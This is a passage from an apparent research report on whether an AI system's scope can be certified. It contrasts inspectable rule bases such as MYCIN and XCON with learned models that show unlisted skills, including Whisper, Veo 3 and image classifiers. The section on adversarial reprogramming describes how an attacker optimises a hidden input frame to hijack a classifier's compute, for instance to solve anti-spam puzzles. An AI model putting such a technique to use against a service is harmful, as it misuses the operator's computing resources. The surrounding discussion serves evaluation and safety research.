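The most commercially successful expert system of the period shows that rule bases could become expensive even when their subject stayed the same. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later called XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1978. The company sold its VAX computers as separate parts, down to individual cables, and sales staff often ordered combinations that did not work. XCON checked each order and added any missing parts. It went into use in 1980 and by 1986 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. One estimate put the savings at $25 million a year.

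XCON's rule base grew from about 700 rules to 6,200 by 1987 and 10,129 by 1989, all for one job. The rules had to change as products changed. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that half the rules changed every year, or about 60 a week in a base of 6,200. They warned that the difficulty of maintaining such a system grows faster than the number of rules. Digital used separate programs for neighbouring jobs, including XSEL for sales staff and XSITE for planning the room where a computer would stand. It retired XCON in the early 1990s.

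Comparing medicine with industry, Schwartz and colleagues thought that programs like XCON succeeded because their domains were limited and mistakes were tolerable. Digital could tolerate a wrong cable more easily than a hospital could tolerate a wrong diagnosis. This suggests that part of the difference between XCON and the medical systems was the standard each had to meet. A developer who accepts more errors can claim a wider scope for the same rules.

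### Three explanations for the failures

McCarthy argued that the programs lacked common sense. In *Common Sense Knowledge* he listed some of what was missing, including knowledge of how situations change after an action, how objects behave in space, and what other people know and want. MYCIN could not tell a doctor what would happen if the patient received penicillin, or tell a hospital administrator when the patient could go home. Its designers could leave such knowledge out because the doctor supplied it. On this view, a program with a wider domain would repeatedly need ordinary knowledge that users had supplied to the narrow version.

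A more practical explanation is that people could not write the knowledge down fast enough. The Stanford group had met this problem in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. *Knowledge Engineering*, an earlier chapter of the MYCIN book, describes how DENDRAL stored the atomic weight of carbon in program code, which somebody had to rewrite whenever a new element or isotope came up. Storing knowledge as separate rules made such changes easier, but the work was still slow. Buchanan cites an estimate by the British researcher Donald Michie that the rule base of one of his systems grew by about two rules a week, including time spent finding and correcting errors. MYCIN's 450 rules took two years, or about four a week.

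Much of that time was spent talking with specialists, who often could not state what they knew in the required form. A "knowledge engineer", who understood both the subject and the program, had to draw out this knowledge and encode it. Adding specialists did not necessarily speed up the work, because their contributions could conflict in ways too subtle for the program or the engineer to detect. The Stanford group put one person, called a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. They considered having a program extract rules from journal articles, but found that preparing the articles took as much thought as writing the rules directly.

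The remaining explanation is that rules interact. They look independent, but Schwartz and colleagues argue that their author has to anticipate how each one will interact with all the others, and that new knowledge often interferes with existing knowledge. MYCIN's arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose two rules each point to *Streptococcus* with a factor of 0.1. Together they give 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the program leaves *Streptococcus* off the list. A specialist extending the program to another infection then adds a rule that also points weakly to *Streptococcus*, with a factor of 0.05. This raises the total to about 0.23, which is over the threshold, and the program starts to consider treatment in cases where it previously would not have.

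The combining formula also works poorly when many rules bear on the same conclusion. Ten separate rules of 0.4, each only weak evidence, raise a conclusion to 0.994, which is close to certainty. MYCIN's builders acknowledged that their method depended on relatively few rules applying at any point. They had also found that the exact factors made little difference within MYCIN's own domain, where specialists needed only four or five degrees of strength. The danger came from adding rules without reconsidering the existing factors.

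A base of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need checking. PUFF's original 64 rules formed 2,016 pairs, its later 400 formed 79,800, and XCON's 6,200 formed more than 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, so these figures exaggerate the work, but they show why an author could not read through every combination. Aikins and colleagues found unexpected side effects even in PUFF, whose subject was small and self-contained.

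There is also evidence that rules left out too much. The Stanford group built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rule base. They had wrongly assumed that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching. A rule might link a symptom directly to a disease but omit the intermediate causes, which a student needs to understand and remember the rule. The rules could not serve a second purpose even within the same field of medicine. McCarthy made a related objection. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one, whereas a rule states it only as a step in one particular procedure.

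Buchanan was less inclined to blame the notation. He thought the MYCIN team could have met its goals with almost any uniform way of writing down separate pieces of knowledge, and that the main issue was how easily people could encode and maintain that knowledge. If he was right, the complaint about rules is largely about labour, since a poor notation makes each addition harder but not impossible. PUFF and XCON support him to some extent, because neither needed much common sense to do its job and both became harder to change as their rule bases grew. The cholera case fits McCarthy's explanation better, because no number of additional rules matching bacteria to drugs would have predicted that the patient would die of dehydration.

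### Cyc's attempt to supply common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. The project aimed to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because their readers already have it. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which Lenat wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert-system research, argues that a person in an unexpected situation can fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject, while an expert system can do neither. Lenat's favourite illustration was a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car.

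The plan was for people to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn mainly by reading, which Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to happen in the 1990s. In 1986 Lenat estimated the project would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the late 2010s Cyc held more than 20 million statements, and its staff had spent well over a thousand person-years on it and were still adding knowledge by hand.

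Cyc produced a very large store of everyday knowledge, along with software that could draw conclusions from it and show the steps. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold applications to government and business, and the Cleveland Clinic used one to help researchers search patient records. But Cyc did not become a general foundation that let developers add a new field of expertise with little effort. This weakens the idea that expert systems lacked only common sense and that enough manual work would supply it. It does not refute McCarthy, who never claimed that a large volume of knowledge would be enough. He considered how to represent simultaneous events, such as a drug acting while a patient loses fluid, a major unsolved problem.

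### What a failed extension can show

People discovered the limits of expert systems when they tried to move a program into another subject, widen its coverage or keep it current. Nobody in this history set out to prove that an expert system was narrow. Yu and colleagues tested whether MYCIN performed its task well, and Digital wanted correct orders.

A failed extension shows that the system lacked the additional competence at the start, since otherwise nobody would have needed to add it. The input claim needs evidence of that absence. The modification claim also depends on how much work it would take to add the competence, and the failed extension provides some evidence of that too.

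For programs of the MYCIN type, the second kind of evidence varies widely. Myers spent more than ten years on less than a third of internal medicine, whereas a medical student supplied the material for CLOT in a short time. If a certificate allowed an engineer to add 63 rules, its modification claim would fail for a system like EMYCIN, at least if a rough prototype counted as competence. If the new skill had to meet the standard MYCIN met in its blinded test, 63 rules from a student would probably not be enough. A limit on effort therefore means little unless the certificate also specifies how good the new skill must be.

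The pace of work also depends on who does it and how much they want the result. Michie estimated two rules a week, while Digital, which had a product line to support, revised about 60. An extension can also stop for reasons unrelated to the program. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that some medical funding agencies expected hospital-ready versions of MYCIN as soon as someone added rules for other infections. After the first three years, the group found money only for its computer science research. Its medical collaborators were also moving on, and it largely stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1977. MYCIN's failure to cover more infections thus partly reflects who was available and what they could get funded, and it cannot show how far a better-supported team would have got.

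## What could reading the rules prove about a hand-written system?

A failed extension is only indirect evidence of what a program could not do. With a program like MYCIN, an inspector can also read the rules. MYCIN could reach a medical conclusion only if some rule contained it, and the rules were short, uniform and few enough for a person or another program to go through. In good conditions, reading them can prove the input claim that nothing a user types will make the program go beyond its job.

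### The things MYCIN had words for

McCarthy started his analysis of MYCIN with its ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN did keep a record of each infection, so by illness McCarthy presumably meant something that runs a course and may kill. The program asked many questions about the current patient, but no variable could stand for one patient or another, so it never compared two people's infections. McCarthy concluded that it would be difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from its experience.

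MYCIN's vocabulary was small enough to count. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes a version with about 200 rules. The builders had 24 standard tests for writing conditions, such as whether an attribute has a given value, and could apply them to 11 kinds of object, such as an organism or a drug, and about 80 attributes, such as an organism's identity. By 1981, according to Buchanan, the program needed about 200 attributes for meningitis, each with between 2 and 100 possible values. He noted that when MYCIN weighed alternative hypotheses, the choices were "fixed in advance in the vocabulary of the rule set".

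The builders stored the permitted answers with each attribute, and MYCIN checked what the doctor typed against them. Researchers came to understand the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. McCarthy reports that the program displayed "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered a new organism like this. That response shows only that the name was not on a list, not that the program detected a case beyond its competence. MYCIN accepted the cholera bacterium, whose name evidently was on the list.

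### Every conclusion from five rules

Suppose a miniature medical program asks a doctor four questions. Is the bacterium's Gram stain positive or negative? Is its shape a rod or a sphere? Does it grow only without air? Is the patient allergic to penicillin? The doctor picks each answer from a menu, which also offers "unknown". The program's vocabulary includes three bacteria (*Bacteroides*, *Streptococcus* and *E. coli*) and four drugs (clindamycin, penicillin, erythromycin and tetracycline). It has five rules:

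1. If the stain is negative, the shape is a rod and the bacterium grows only without air, then it is *Bacteroides*.
2. If the stain is positive and the shape is a sphere, then it is *Streptococcus*.
3. If it is *Bacteroides*, recommend clindamycin.
4. If it is *Streptococcus* and the patient is not allergic to penicillin, recommend penicillin.
5. If it is *Streptococcus* and the patient is allergic to penicillin, recommend erythromycin.

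Rule 1 is close to a real MYCIN rule in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, although the original includes a certainty factor of 0.6. The others are simplified for illustration.

To find everything this program could conclude, an inspector lists every possible answer to all four questions, including contradictory answers. She then looks for rules whose conditions are all on her list. Rules 1 and 2 qualify, so she adds *Bacteroides* and *Streptococcus*. On her second pass, rules 3, 4 and 5 qualify, because they need only a bacterium and, in two cases, an answer about the allergy. She adds clindamycin, penicillin and erythromycin. A third pass adds nothing, so she stops.

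She has found two bacteria and three drugs. The program can never recommend tetracycline or identify *E. coli*, although both are in its vocabulary, because no rule has either as its conclusion. It also cannot recommend insulin, which its vocabulary does not include.

This is a proof because no real consultation can supply more facts than the inspector started with. Each condition only requires some fact to be present, so extra facts may let more rules apply but never stop one from applying. Anything a doctor could get out of the program must therefore be on the inspector's list. The inspector could also ignore any "unless" conditions and certainty factors, since doing so might add outputs the program can't produce but would never omit one it can.

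A tester could reach the same result for the miniature program by running all 3^4 = 81 possible consultations (four questions with three possible answers each). But 200 attributes with only two values each would allow 2^200 combinations, or more than 10^60, which is too many to run. The inspector's method is still quick at that size. She checks every rule once per pass, and every pass except the last must add at least one new rule. A base of 450 rules would therefore take at most 451 passes, or about 200,000 rule checks, which a computer could do in seconds.

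The proof covers the program's conclusions, but not all the text it displays. In a sample consultation printed by Davis and colleagues, MYCIN asks for the patient's name and later asks how sick "Fred Smith" is. If a doctor entered the name as "Diabetes", that word would appear in a later question, but the program still could not diagnose diabetes. MYCIN also calculated doses. At 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram patient would get 119 milligrams of one antibiotic. An inspector could not list every possible dose, but she could work out the range from the formula and the weights the program accepts.

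### Early programs for checking rules

In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe at Stanford described a program that read another program's rules in a similar way, though to find faults rather than to certify narrowness. They explain in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. Their program checked the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised doctors on treating cancer patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans.

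The checker looked for four kinds of problem. Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation but give different results, and they are redundant if they give the same result. One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions. A rule is missing if a situation requires a conclusion that no rule gives.

To find these problems, the checker grouped the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. It then made a table of every combination of the conditions those rules used. In the table Suwa and colleagues show for the drug Cytoxan, the dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations.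 Two had no rule, and another had two redundant rules.

In one other combination, two rules conflicted. The patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, but only one of the rules reduced it. A doctor following the other rule could have given a weakened patient too much of a toxic drug.

The book version of the article, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describes how the team used the checker while building ONCOCIN. The checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicting and redundant rules, usually caused by assigning a rule to the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and the resulting discussion showed the team that several yes-or-no variables were better treated as values of a single variable. The chapter gives no count of the errors, so it is evidence that the method was useful but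 doesn't show how many errors the checker missed.

The checker still needed people who knew medicine, because it assumed that every combination should have a rule, and some combinations, such as a pregnant man, cannot occur. The tables were also easier to interpret for ONCOCIN than they would have been for MYCIN. ONCOCIN treated every value as certain, so only one row could apply at a time, whereas MYCIN could hold several competing values at once. Redundant rules were also a more serious problem in MYCIN, because two rules that used the same evidence would count it twice. Under MYCIN's combining formula, evidence worth 0.4 would then count as 0.64.

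Later checkers examined whole chains of rules. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for rule bases written with Lockheed's expert system software. CHECK also looked for circular rules, dead ends and unreachable clauses, and charted how the rules depended on one another. An inspector who wanted to know what a rule-based program could conclude would need a similar chart.

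### What a list of possible conclusions leaves out

Listing the conclusions a system can reach does not show that any of them is correct. MYCIN's list would include tetracycline, but the calculation would not identify it as inadequate treatment for cholera. Someone still has to judge the advice, as the specialists did for Yu and colleagues.

The list also does not show when the program will reach each conclusion. Unforeseen interactions between rules might lead it to recommend a drug for ordinary cases that was meant for one rare infection. This matters less for a certificate of narrowness than for safety, because the rules cannot produce a conclusion outside the list, provided the list is complete and the rules stay the same.

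That condition can fail. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King describe a program with five rules for adding single-digit numbers. They remark that even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour of such a program may not be evident from a review of its rules. This program also writes new rules to store its results. After adding 4 and 2, it has seven new rules that an inspector who approved the original five would not have reviewed.

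The rules are also only part of the program. Suwa and colleagues distinguish between checking the rules and verifying that the reasoning program applies them correctly. The inspector's proof assumes that the reasoning program never adds a conclusion that doesn't come from the rules, so somebody has to examine that code as well. A single examination could serve many systems, since PUFF, SACON and CLOT all used the reasoning program from MYCIN.

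### Rice's theorem

The five-rule program is easy to analyse partly because its rules only match facts from a fixed list and add other facts from the same list. Many rule languages allow much more. Davis and King point out that a programmer can write a set of rules to imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, so a language that allows this can express any computation.

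One example is OPS5, which XCON's developers used. In *OPS5 User's Manual*, Forgy (1981) calls it a programming language for production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. Its vocabulary is also open. According to the *OPS5 Reference*, a programmer declares the names of attributes but not the type of value each holds, so a student's grade average could be 3, 2.45, pi or even "Howdy-Doody".

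For languages this powerful, a theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 rules out a general method of inspection. It covers properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input, such as "never recommends insulin, whatever the user types." If some programs in the language have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

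No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever recommend insulin. Suppose an inspector had such a procedure. She could take any program, fix its input, hide its output, and add an instruction at the end to recommend insulin. The new program would recommend insulin if and only if the original finished running. Her procedure would therefore tell her whether a given program finishes on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do this.

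The theorem rules out any method that works for every program. An inspector could still prove something about a particular program, and she may well succeed with a simple one written in OPS5. She could also use a checker that sometimes returns "cannot tell", and refuse a certificate in those cases. A supplier who wanted the certificate would then have a reason to write programs the checker could handle.

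Rice's theorem does not apply to the miniature medical program, because its language cannot express every computation. The program has a finite list of facts and no rule can create a new kind of fact, so the inspector's passes must end. Any real computer also has a finite number of states, but this rarely helps, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. The inspector needs a language simple enough that she does not have to check each one.

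Van Melle explains that MYCIN's rules could contain any function of LISP, a general-purpose programming language, though a small set of standard tests made up the vast majority of the rules. Each test had a template describing its parts, so other sections of MYCIN could read the rules. An inspector could run her calculation on the rules that used only these tests, but would have to examine the rest by hand. Davis and colleagues found that very few of their rules needed a significantly different method, so the manual work would have been manageable, but only because the builders had mostly kept to their own conventions.

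The restricted language and fixed vocabulary therefore make the proof possible, regardless of who wrote the rules. People wrote XCON's rules by hand, but in a language for which no general check exists. If a statistical program had extracted the same five medical rules from hospital records, the inspector's calculation would be the same. A fixed vocabulary also helps with the shop assistant that can only choose among two hundred prepared replies, because an inspector can read them all without understanding the language model that chooses among them.

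For the medical program, the result supports the input claim but not the modification claim. An engineer would need only a few minutes to add the word "insulin" and a sixth rule that recommends it. The inspector could repeat her calculation just as quickly, but somebody would have to tell her that the rules had changed. For XCON, Digital would have had to tell her about changes every week.

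## Why is the scope of a learned model harder to establish?

The inspector's proof about the miniature medical program needed a list of facts and a list of rules, but a learned model has neither for her to read. The model's developer chooses a score, called the training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise it. The inspector can look at every weight, sometimes billions of them, but none is labelled with the conclusion it supports.

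### An output for every input

Consider an image classifier, a network that names what is in a picture. It takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers. A fixed series of calculations turns these into 1,000 raw scores, one for each label it can give, such as "ostrich". The last step converts the raw scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

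Here z_k is the raw score for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between the scores matter. The model can therefore appear confident in one label even when the picture matches every label poorly.

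The classifier's arithmetic has no step for rejecting a picture. Static from an untuned television has the right number of pixels, so the classifier labels it. MYCIN at least rejected names that were not on its lists. A developer can add a filter that rejects pictures whose top probability is low, but the example shows why the filter would miss some pictures it should reject.

A tester therefore has to find the limits of a learned model's competence by judging the quality of each output, because she can't find them by looking for inputs the model rejects. She can judge outputs only for tasks she has thought of.

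### The same weights for many tasks

In the miniature medical program, deleting rule 3 removes clindamycin from the possible recommendations and changes nothing else. A network rarely has a part that affects only one output. A weight in an early layer usually contributes to most outputs, and the calculations that detect edges in pictures of dogs also detect edges in pictures of lorries.

*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes one network that draws pictures, outlines objects in photographs and estimates how far away they are, using the same weights for each task and changing only the prompt. An inspector trying to certify that the network could draw but not estimate distances would have no separate distance module to look for. Attempts to remove one skill by deleting weights often damage others.

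### Broad skill from a narrow objective

Developers train a language model largely to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Aguirre argues that doing this well requires many different abilities, so it is misleading to call language models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that prediction is a single task. Suppose a web page gives a recipe in English and then in Spanish. A model that can translate will predict the Spanish words better than one that can't, so training rewards translation even though developers never set it as a task. Aguirre adds that developers then train the models on people's ratings of many kinds of work, which broadens them further.

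The breadth comes from the data as much as from the objective. A model trained to predict the next move in records of chess games has the same kind of objective, but its training does not reward translation.

Before large language models, developers built separate models for translation, question answering and summarisation. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, recount how general models replaced most of these, even though GPT-3, an early general model, did worse than specialised models on many tasks. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the name of the training objective. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in systems built for one job. In each case it matters whether the extra skill was already in the model or came from the adapter, which is whatever the researchers added to give the model the new task and read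 out its answer.

### Image classifiers that counted squares

In the oldest of these experiments, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six image classifiers that other people had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They left the weights unchanged and made the networks do new tasks by changing only the input images.

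One of the tasks was counting. Elsayed and colleagues drew between one and ten small squares in an image of 36 by 36 pixels, placed it in the middle of a full-sized picture and filled the rest with a coloured frame. They let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then adjusted the frame until the network gave the right stand-in label, by searching for the frame values W that make this quantity as small as possible:

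−log P(h(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²

X is the framed picture, y is the correct count and h(y) is the label that stands for that count. The first term shrinks as the network gives that label a higher probability. The second term penalizes extreme frame values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After the search, the same frame went around every picture.

The six networks counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. With other frames, they identified handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories with 59% to 69% accuracy.

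A frame can do this only because the network is non-linear. Let x be a number from the small picture and θ a number from the frame. If the network's score were 2x + 3θ, changing θ would shift every score by the same amount without changing how the score depends on x. But if the score includes the product xθ, that term is x when θ = 1 and −x when θ = −1, so the frame determines how the network uses the picture. Real networks contain many such interactions.

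It is less clear where the counting skill came from. The frame is identical for every picture, so it can't contain the answer for any particular one, and the network must do the part of the computation that depends on the picture. But the network had no counting skill that a user could simply ask for. Elsayed and colleagues set the frame's roughly 264,000 adjustable values over 100,000 rounds of training on pictures with known counts. They also scrambled the pixels of the handwritten digits in a fixed way, so they no longer looked like anything in a photograph, and the networks still scored about 97%. This suggests that the attack used the network as a flexible calculator and did not draw on what it had learned about pictures.

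If that were all, a network with random weights might do equally well. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on the digits with six untrained networks. Five scored between 10% and 45%, but the sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93%, close to its 95% after training. Training therefore helped in most cases. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because random weights are badly scaled, which would make a good frame harder to find.

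Later theory supports the idea that the adapter can supply much of the skill. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), Englert and Lazić proved that an attacker can reprogram a two-layer network with random weights to arbitrarily high accuracy. The proof applies to a simple kind of artificial data and to networks no wider than their input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its success at the new task can't be evidence of a hidden skill.

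The result creates a problem for a certificate's input claim. A classifier's 1,000 labels are a fixed list, like the conclusions of the medical program or the two hundred prepared replies of the restricted shop assistant. An inspector could read them all and confirm that none is a number, but the attack defeats this check by giving the labels new meanings. A user could in principle do the same with the miniature medical program by agreeing that "penicillin" means yes, but its five rules compute so little that he would have to do nearly all the work himself.

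The attacker needs a copy of the weights to find a frame, but he can then use it on a product that only accepts pictures. Elsayed and colleagues also hid the frame and the digit inside an ordinary photograph, which lowered accuracy somewhat, so a person checking a single upload might notice nothing. However, the attacker gains little, because the score on the colour photographs was about what researchers expect from a simple network trained directly for the task, and he needs labelled examples of the task either way. The main danger that Elsayed and colleagues describe is theft of computing power, for instance by making an online photo service solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts. A buyer might care about that, but a treaty inspector looking for general competence would learn little from it.

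### Unlisted skills in a speech recogniser

Speech recognition gives stronger evidence of skills inside the model. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a family of speech recognisers with 39 million to 1.55 billion weights. OpenAI trained them on about 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text. The multilingual versions learned to transcribe speech, identify the language and translate other languages into English. The English-only versions learned to transcribe speech and mark the timing of the words.

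Users choose the language and task for the multilingual versions of Whisper with short markers. In *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested Whisper on conversations that mixed Mandarin and English. It sometimes mistakenly translated the English parts into Mandarin, although its training had covered translation only into English.

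They then tested this systematically. The "translate" marker produced only English text, so they combined the "transcribe" marker with the marker for the language they wanted. When the recording was in English, the language marker didn't match it, and Whisper translated the speech. This raised its score on a standard measure of translation quality, where higher is better, from 0.4 to 18.1 for German, from 8.8 to 12.8 for Russian and from 0.8 to 13.1 for French. The best systems in their comparison that were trained for the task scored 32.4, 20.0 and 23.1 respectively.

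Peng and colleagues helped Whisper from outside the model by blocking words that did not fit the target language, for example by allowing only Cyrillic script for Russian. This raised the scores, but banning Latin letters doesn't determine which Russian word is correct, and Whisper also translated without the restriction. Most of the skill must therefore have been in the weights. They think that phrases with similar meanings in different languages probably have similar representations inside the model.

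Another of their experiments shows the opposite case. They wanted Whisper to use the images in a video to help it transcribe the sound, so they used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with words, to name objects on the screen. They then gave Whisper those names as if they were text from earlier in the recording. The error rate of one English-only version of Whisper fell from 8.35% to 7.60%. Whisper used the names, but only CLIP processed the images, so a certificate that described Whisper as able to interpret video would attribute CLIP's ability to Whisper.

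In *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023) tested Whisper on sounds further from speech, such as city noise, coughs and music. They measured how likely it was to write each of several sentences, such as "This is a sound of" followed by a possible label, and took the label in the most likely sentence as its answer. Across eight collections of recordings, the largest version was right 30.0% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for guessing.

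Whisper favoured some labels regardless of the recording, and a simple correction for this bias raised the average to 48.2%. In one test of emotions, Whisper mostly chose "sad". Ma and colleagues also measured the bias using the uneven probabilities Whisper gave for silence and white noise. To see how the correction works, suppose Whisper's average probabilities over all recordings are 80% for "sad" and 20% for "happy". For one cheerful recording, it gives 70% and 30%. "Sad" still has the higher probability, but dividing each figure by its average gives 0.875 for "sad" and 1.5 for "happy", so the corrected answer is "happy". Ma and colleagues used a more exact version of this. The correction needs other recordings and an assumption about how common each label is, but it adds no information about the recording being classified. It therefore could not have revealed an ability to recognise coughs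 or music unless the weights already held information about them.

Whisper's 48.2% average beat the 39.0% of CLAP, a system trained to match sounds with descriptions, but its accuracy varied widely between tasks. It identified human sounds such as coughs 84.9% of the time, but counted the people speaking correctly only 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for guessing.

In these experiments, a mid-sized English-only version of Whisper, with 769 million weights, averaged 38.7% after the correction, although its developers had trained it only on English speech and its timing. The transcriber trained from scratch could well have similar unlisted skills if its size and training data are similar.

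Whether such skills would break the input claim depends on what a user can access. Ma and colleagues supplied the possible answers and read the probabilities inside the model. An ordinary customer, who uploads a recording and gets back a transcript, could not run this test. If a developer lets customers set the language and task markers, they can try the translation trick, but restricting words as Peng and colleagues did requires more access.

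### Video generators as vision systems

Since 2023, researchers have found a wider range of unlisted skills in models that generate pictures and video. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3, the company's video generator, by giving it a starting image and a written instruction. For a maze, the instruction described a red circle sliding along the white path to a green circle. The model produced an eight-second video, and the researchers checked whether the red circle had crossed a wall.

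"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports results from 18,384 generated videos, covering 62 tasks informally and seven with measurements. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, below the 0.90 of the best specialised system. It did worse than random guessing at visual puzzles that required it to reflect or rotate an object.

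The adapter is harder to rule out here than it was with Whisper. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this language model probably solved some tasks itself, including a Sudoku. They gave the images of mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation problem to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, which could not solve them reliably, so the video generator probably contributed to those tasks. Its contribution to the many other tasks is less certain, and all the scores measure the rewriter and the generator together.

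Wiedemer and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the wording of the instruction and the starting image affect the results so much. In the symmetry puzzles, scores with the best and worst instructions differed by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and 64 on random patterns. A tester who chose a poor instruction might have reported that Veo 3 couldn't complete a symmetrical pattern.

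In 2026, Gabeur and colleagues, also mostly at Google, gave one such model, the image generator Nano Banana Pro, a little more training. They mixed a small amount of data about vision tasks into its usual training data and taught it to answer with coloured pictures. For example, when asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, the model returns an image in which a program can pick out the yellow pixels. On a test of labelling every part of a street scene, it scored 69.9, against 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialised system. Neither had trained on the test's own examples, and a system that had done so scored 84.2.

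Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already understood pictures, and that their training only had to bring out that understanding. Its ability to generate pictures changed little, which fits their account. But they changed the weights, so their result counts against the modification claim and is weaker evidence about the input claim. In two of their tests, the generator worked with a Gemini language model, which may have supplied part of the skill. Google presents Nano Banana as the image generator of its Gemini family, so it may not represent a system that learned only from pictures.

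Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*. They adapted a video generator to tasks such as estimating depth and locating the joints of a body, mostly with computer-generated training videos. They then gave the same further training to models of similar size that had first been trained on video in other ways. The video generator did best at estimating depth. Since the further training was the same, the difference must come mainly from what the models had learned before.

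Wang and colleagues' adapted video generator matched leading specialised systems with between 7 and 500 times less training data. This is the most relevant result in these experiments for a modification claim. If a certificate allowed an engineer a fixed number of training examples, a video generator might gain a new skill well within the limit, while a network starting from random weights would not. Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained only on artificial videos of people worked on real videos, and on animals and robots. An evaluator who inspected the added training data would have found no animals in it.

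### Learned models that stay narrow

Not every learned model is general. Aguirre asserts, without measuring it, that a top chess program may choose moves no person could predict but will not generally do anything except play chess. This is hard to dispute. A chess network takes in a position and outputs a move. Someone could assign a letter to each move and look for positions that make the network spell out a paragraph, but they would have to know the paragraph already, so they would have written it, not the network.

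The skills found in these experiments were also close to what each model had learned to handle. The classifiers sorted pictures, Whisper worked on sound and the video generators solved visual problems. This is partly because the researchers looked for nearby skills, so it doesn't show that the models lacked distant ones. But a model can use a distant skill only if its inputs and outputs can express it, and it can have learned the skill only if something in training would have produced it.

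Size also seems to matter. The smallest versions of Whisper averaged 11% to 12% on the sound tests before any correction, barely above guessing, and scores rose steadily with the number of weights. An evaluator can learn a model's size and form of output without running it, and these facts may support a claim that a capability is absent when tests alone cannot.

Neither size nor purpose is enough, though. Ma and colleagues ran the same sound tests on MMS, a speech recogniser with about a billion weights, more than the mid-sized Whisper. Even after the correction, it averaged 10.5%, no better than guessing. Its developers had trained it to transcribe recordings of the New Testament in 1,107 languages, so learning to recognise dogs or traffic may have been of little use in training. Ma and colleagues offer another explanation, that MMS may be unable to assign a sensible probability to a sentence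 nobody speaks because it has to match its text to the recording moment by moment. If so, the weights might hold information about sounds that this adapter could not reach. An evaluator who had only the 10.5% score could not tell which explanation was right.

Unlike all the systems in these experiments, the shop assistant both takes and produces ordinary text. The customer with the two laptops needed no trained frame, relabelled outputs or access to probabilities, and nobody can reasonably attribute the skill of writing the program to his message.

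### Rule bases and learned models compared

The rule bases in this comparison are those with a fixed vocabulary and a restricted language, like the miniature medical program.

| | Rule base | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | An inspector can read every fact and conclusion | Labels may form a fixed list, but users can give them new meanings; text and images are open-ended |
| Behaviour outside the declared scope | Rejects unlisted words, but may give bad advice about listed ones | Returns an output for any input of the right shape, including noise |
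| Separability | An inspector can find and delete the rules behind a conclusion, though rules can interact | The same weights serve many tasks, so a skill rarely has a part of its own |
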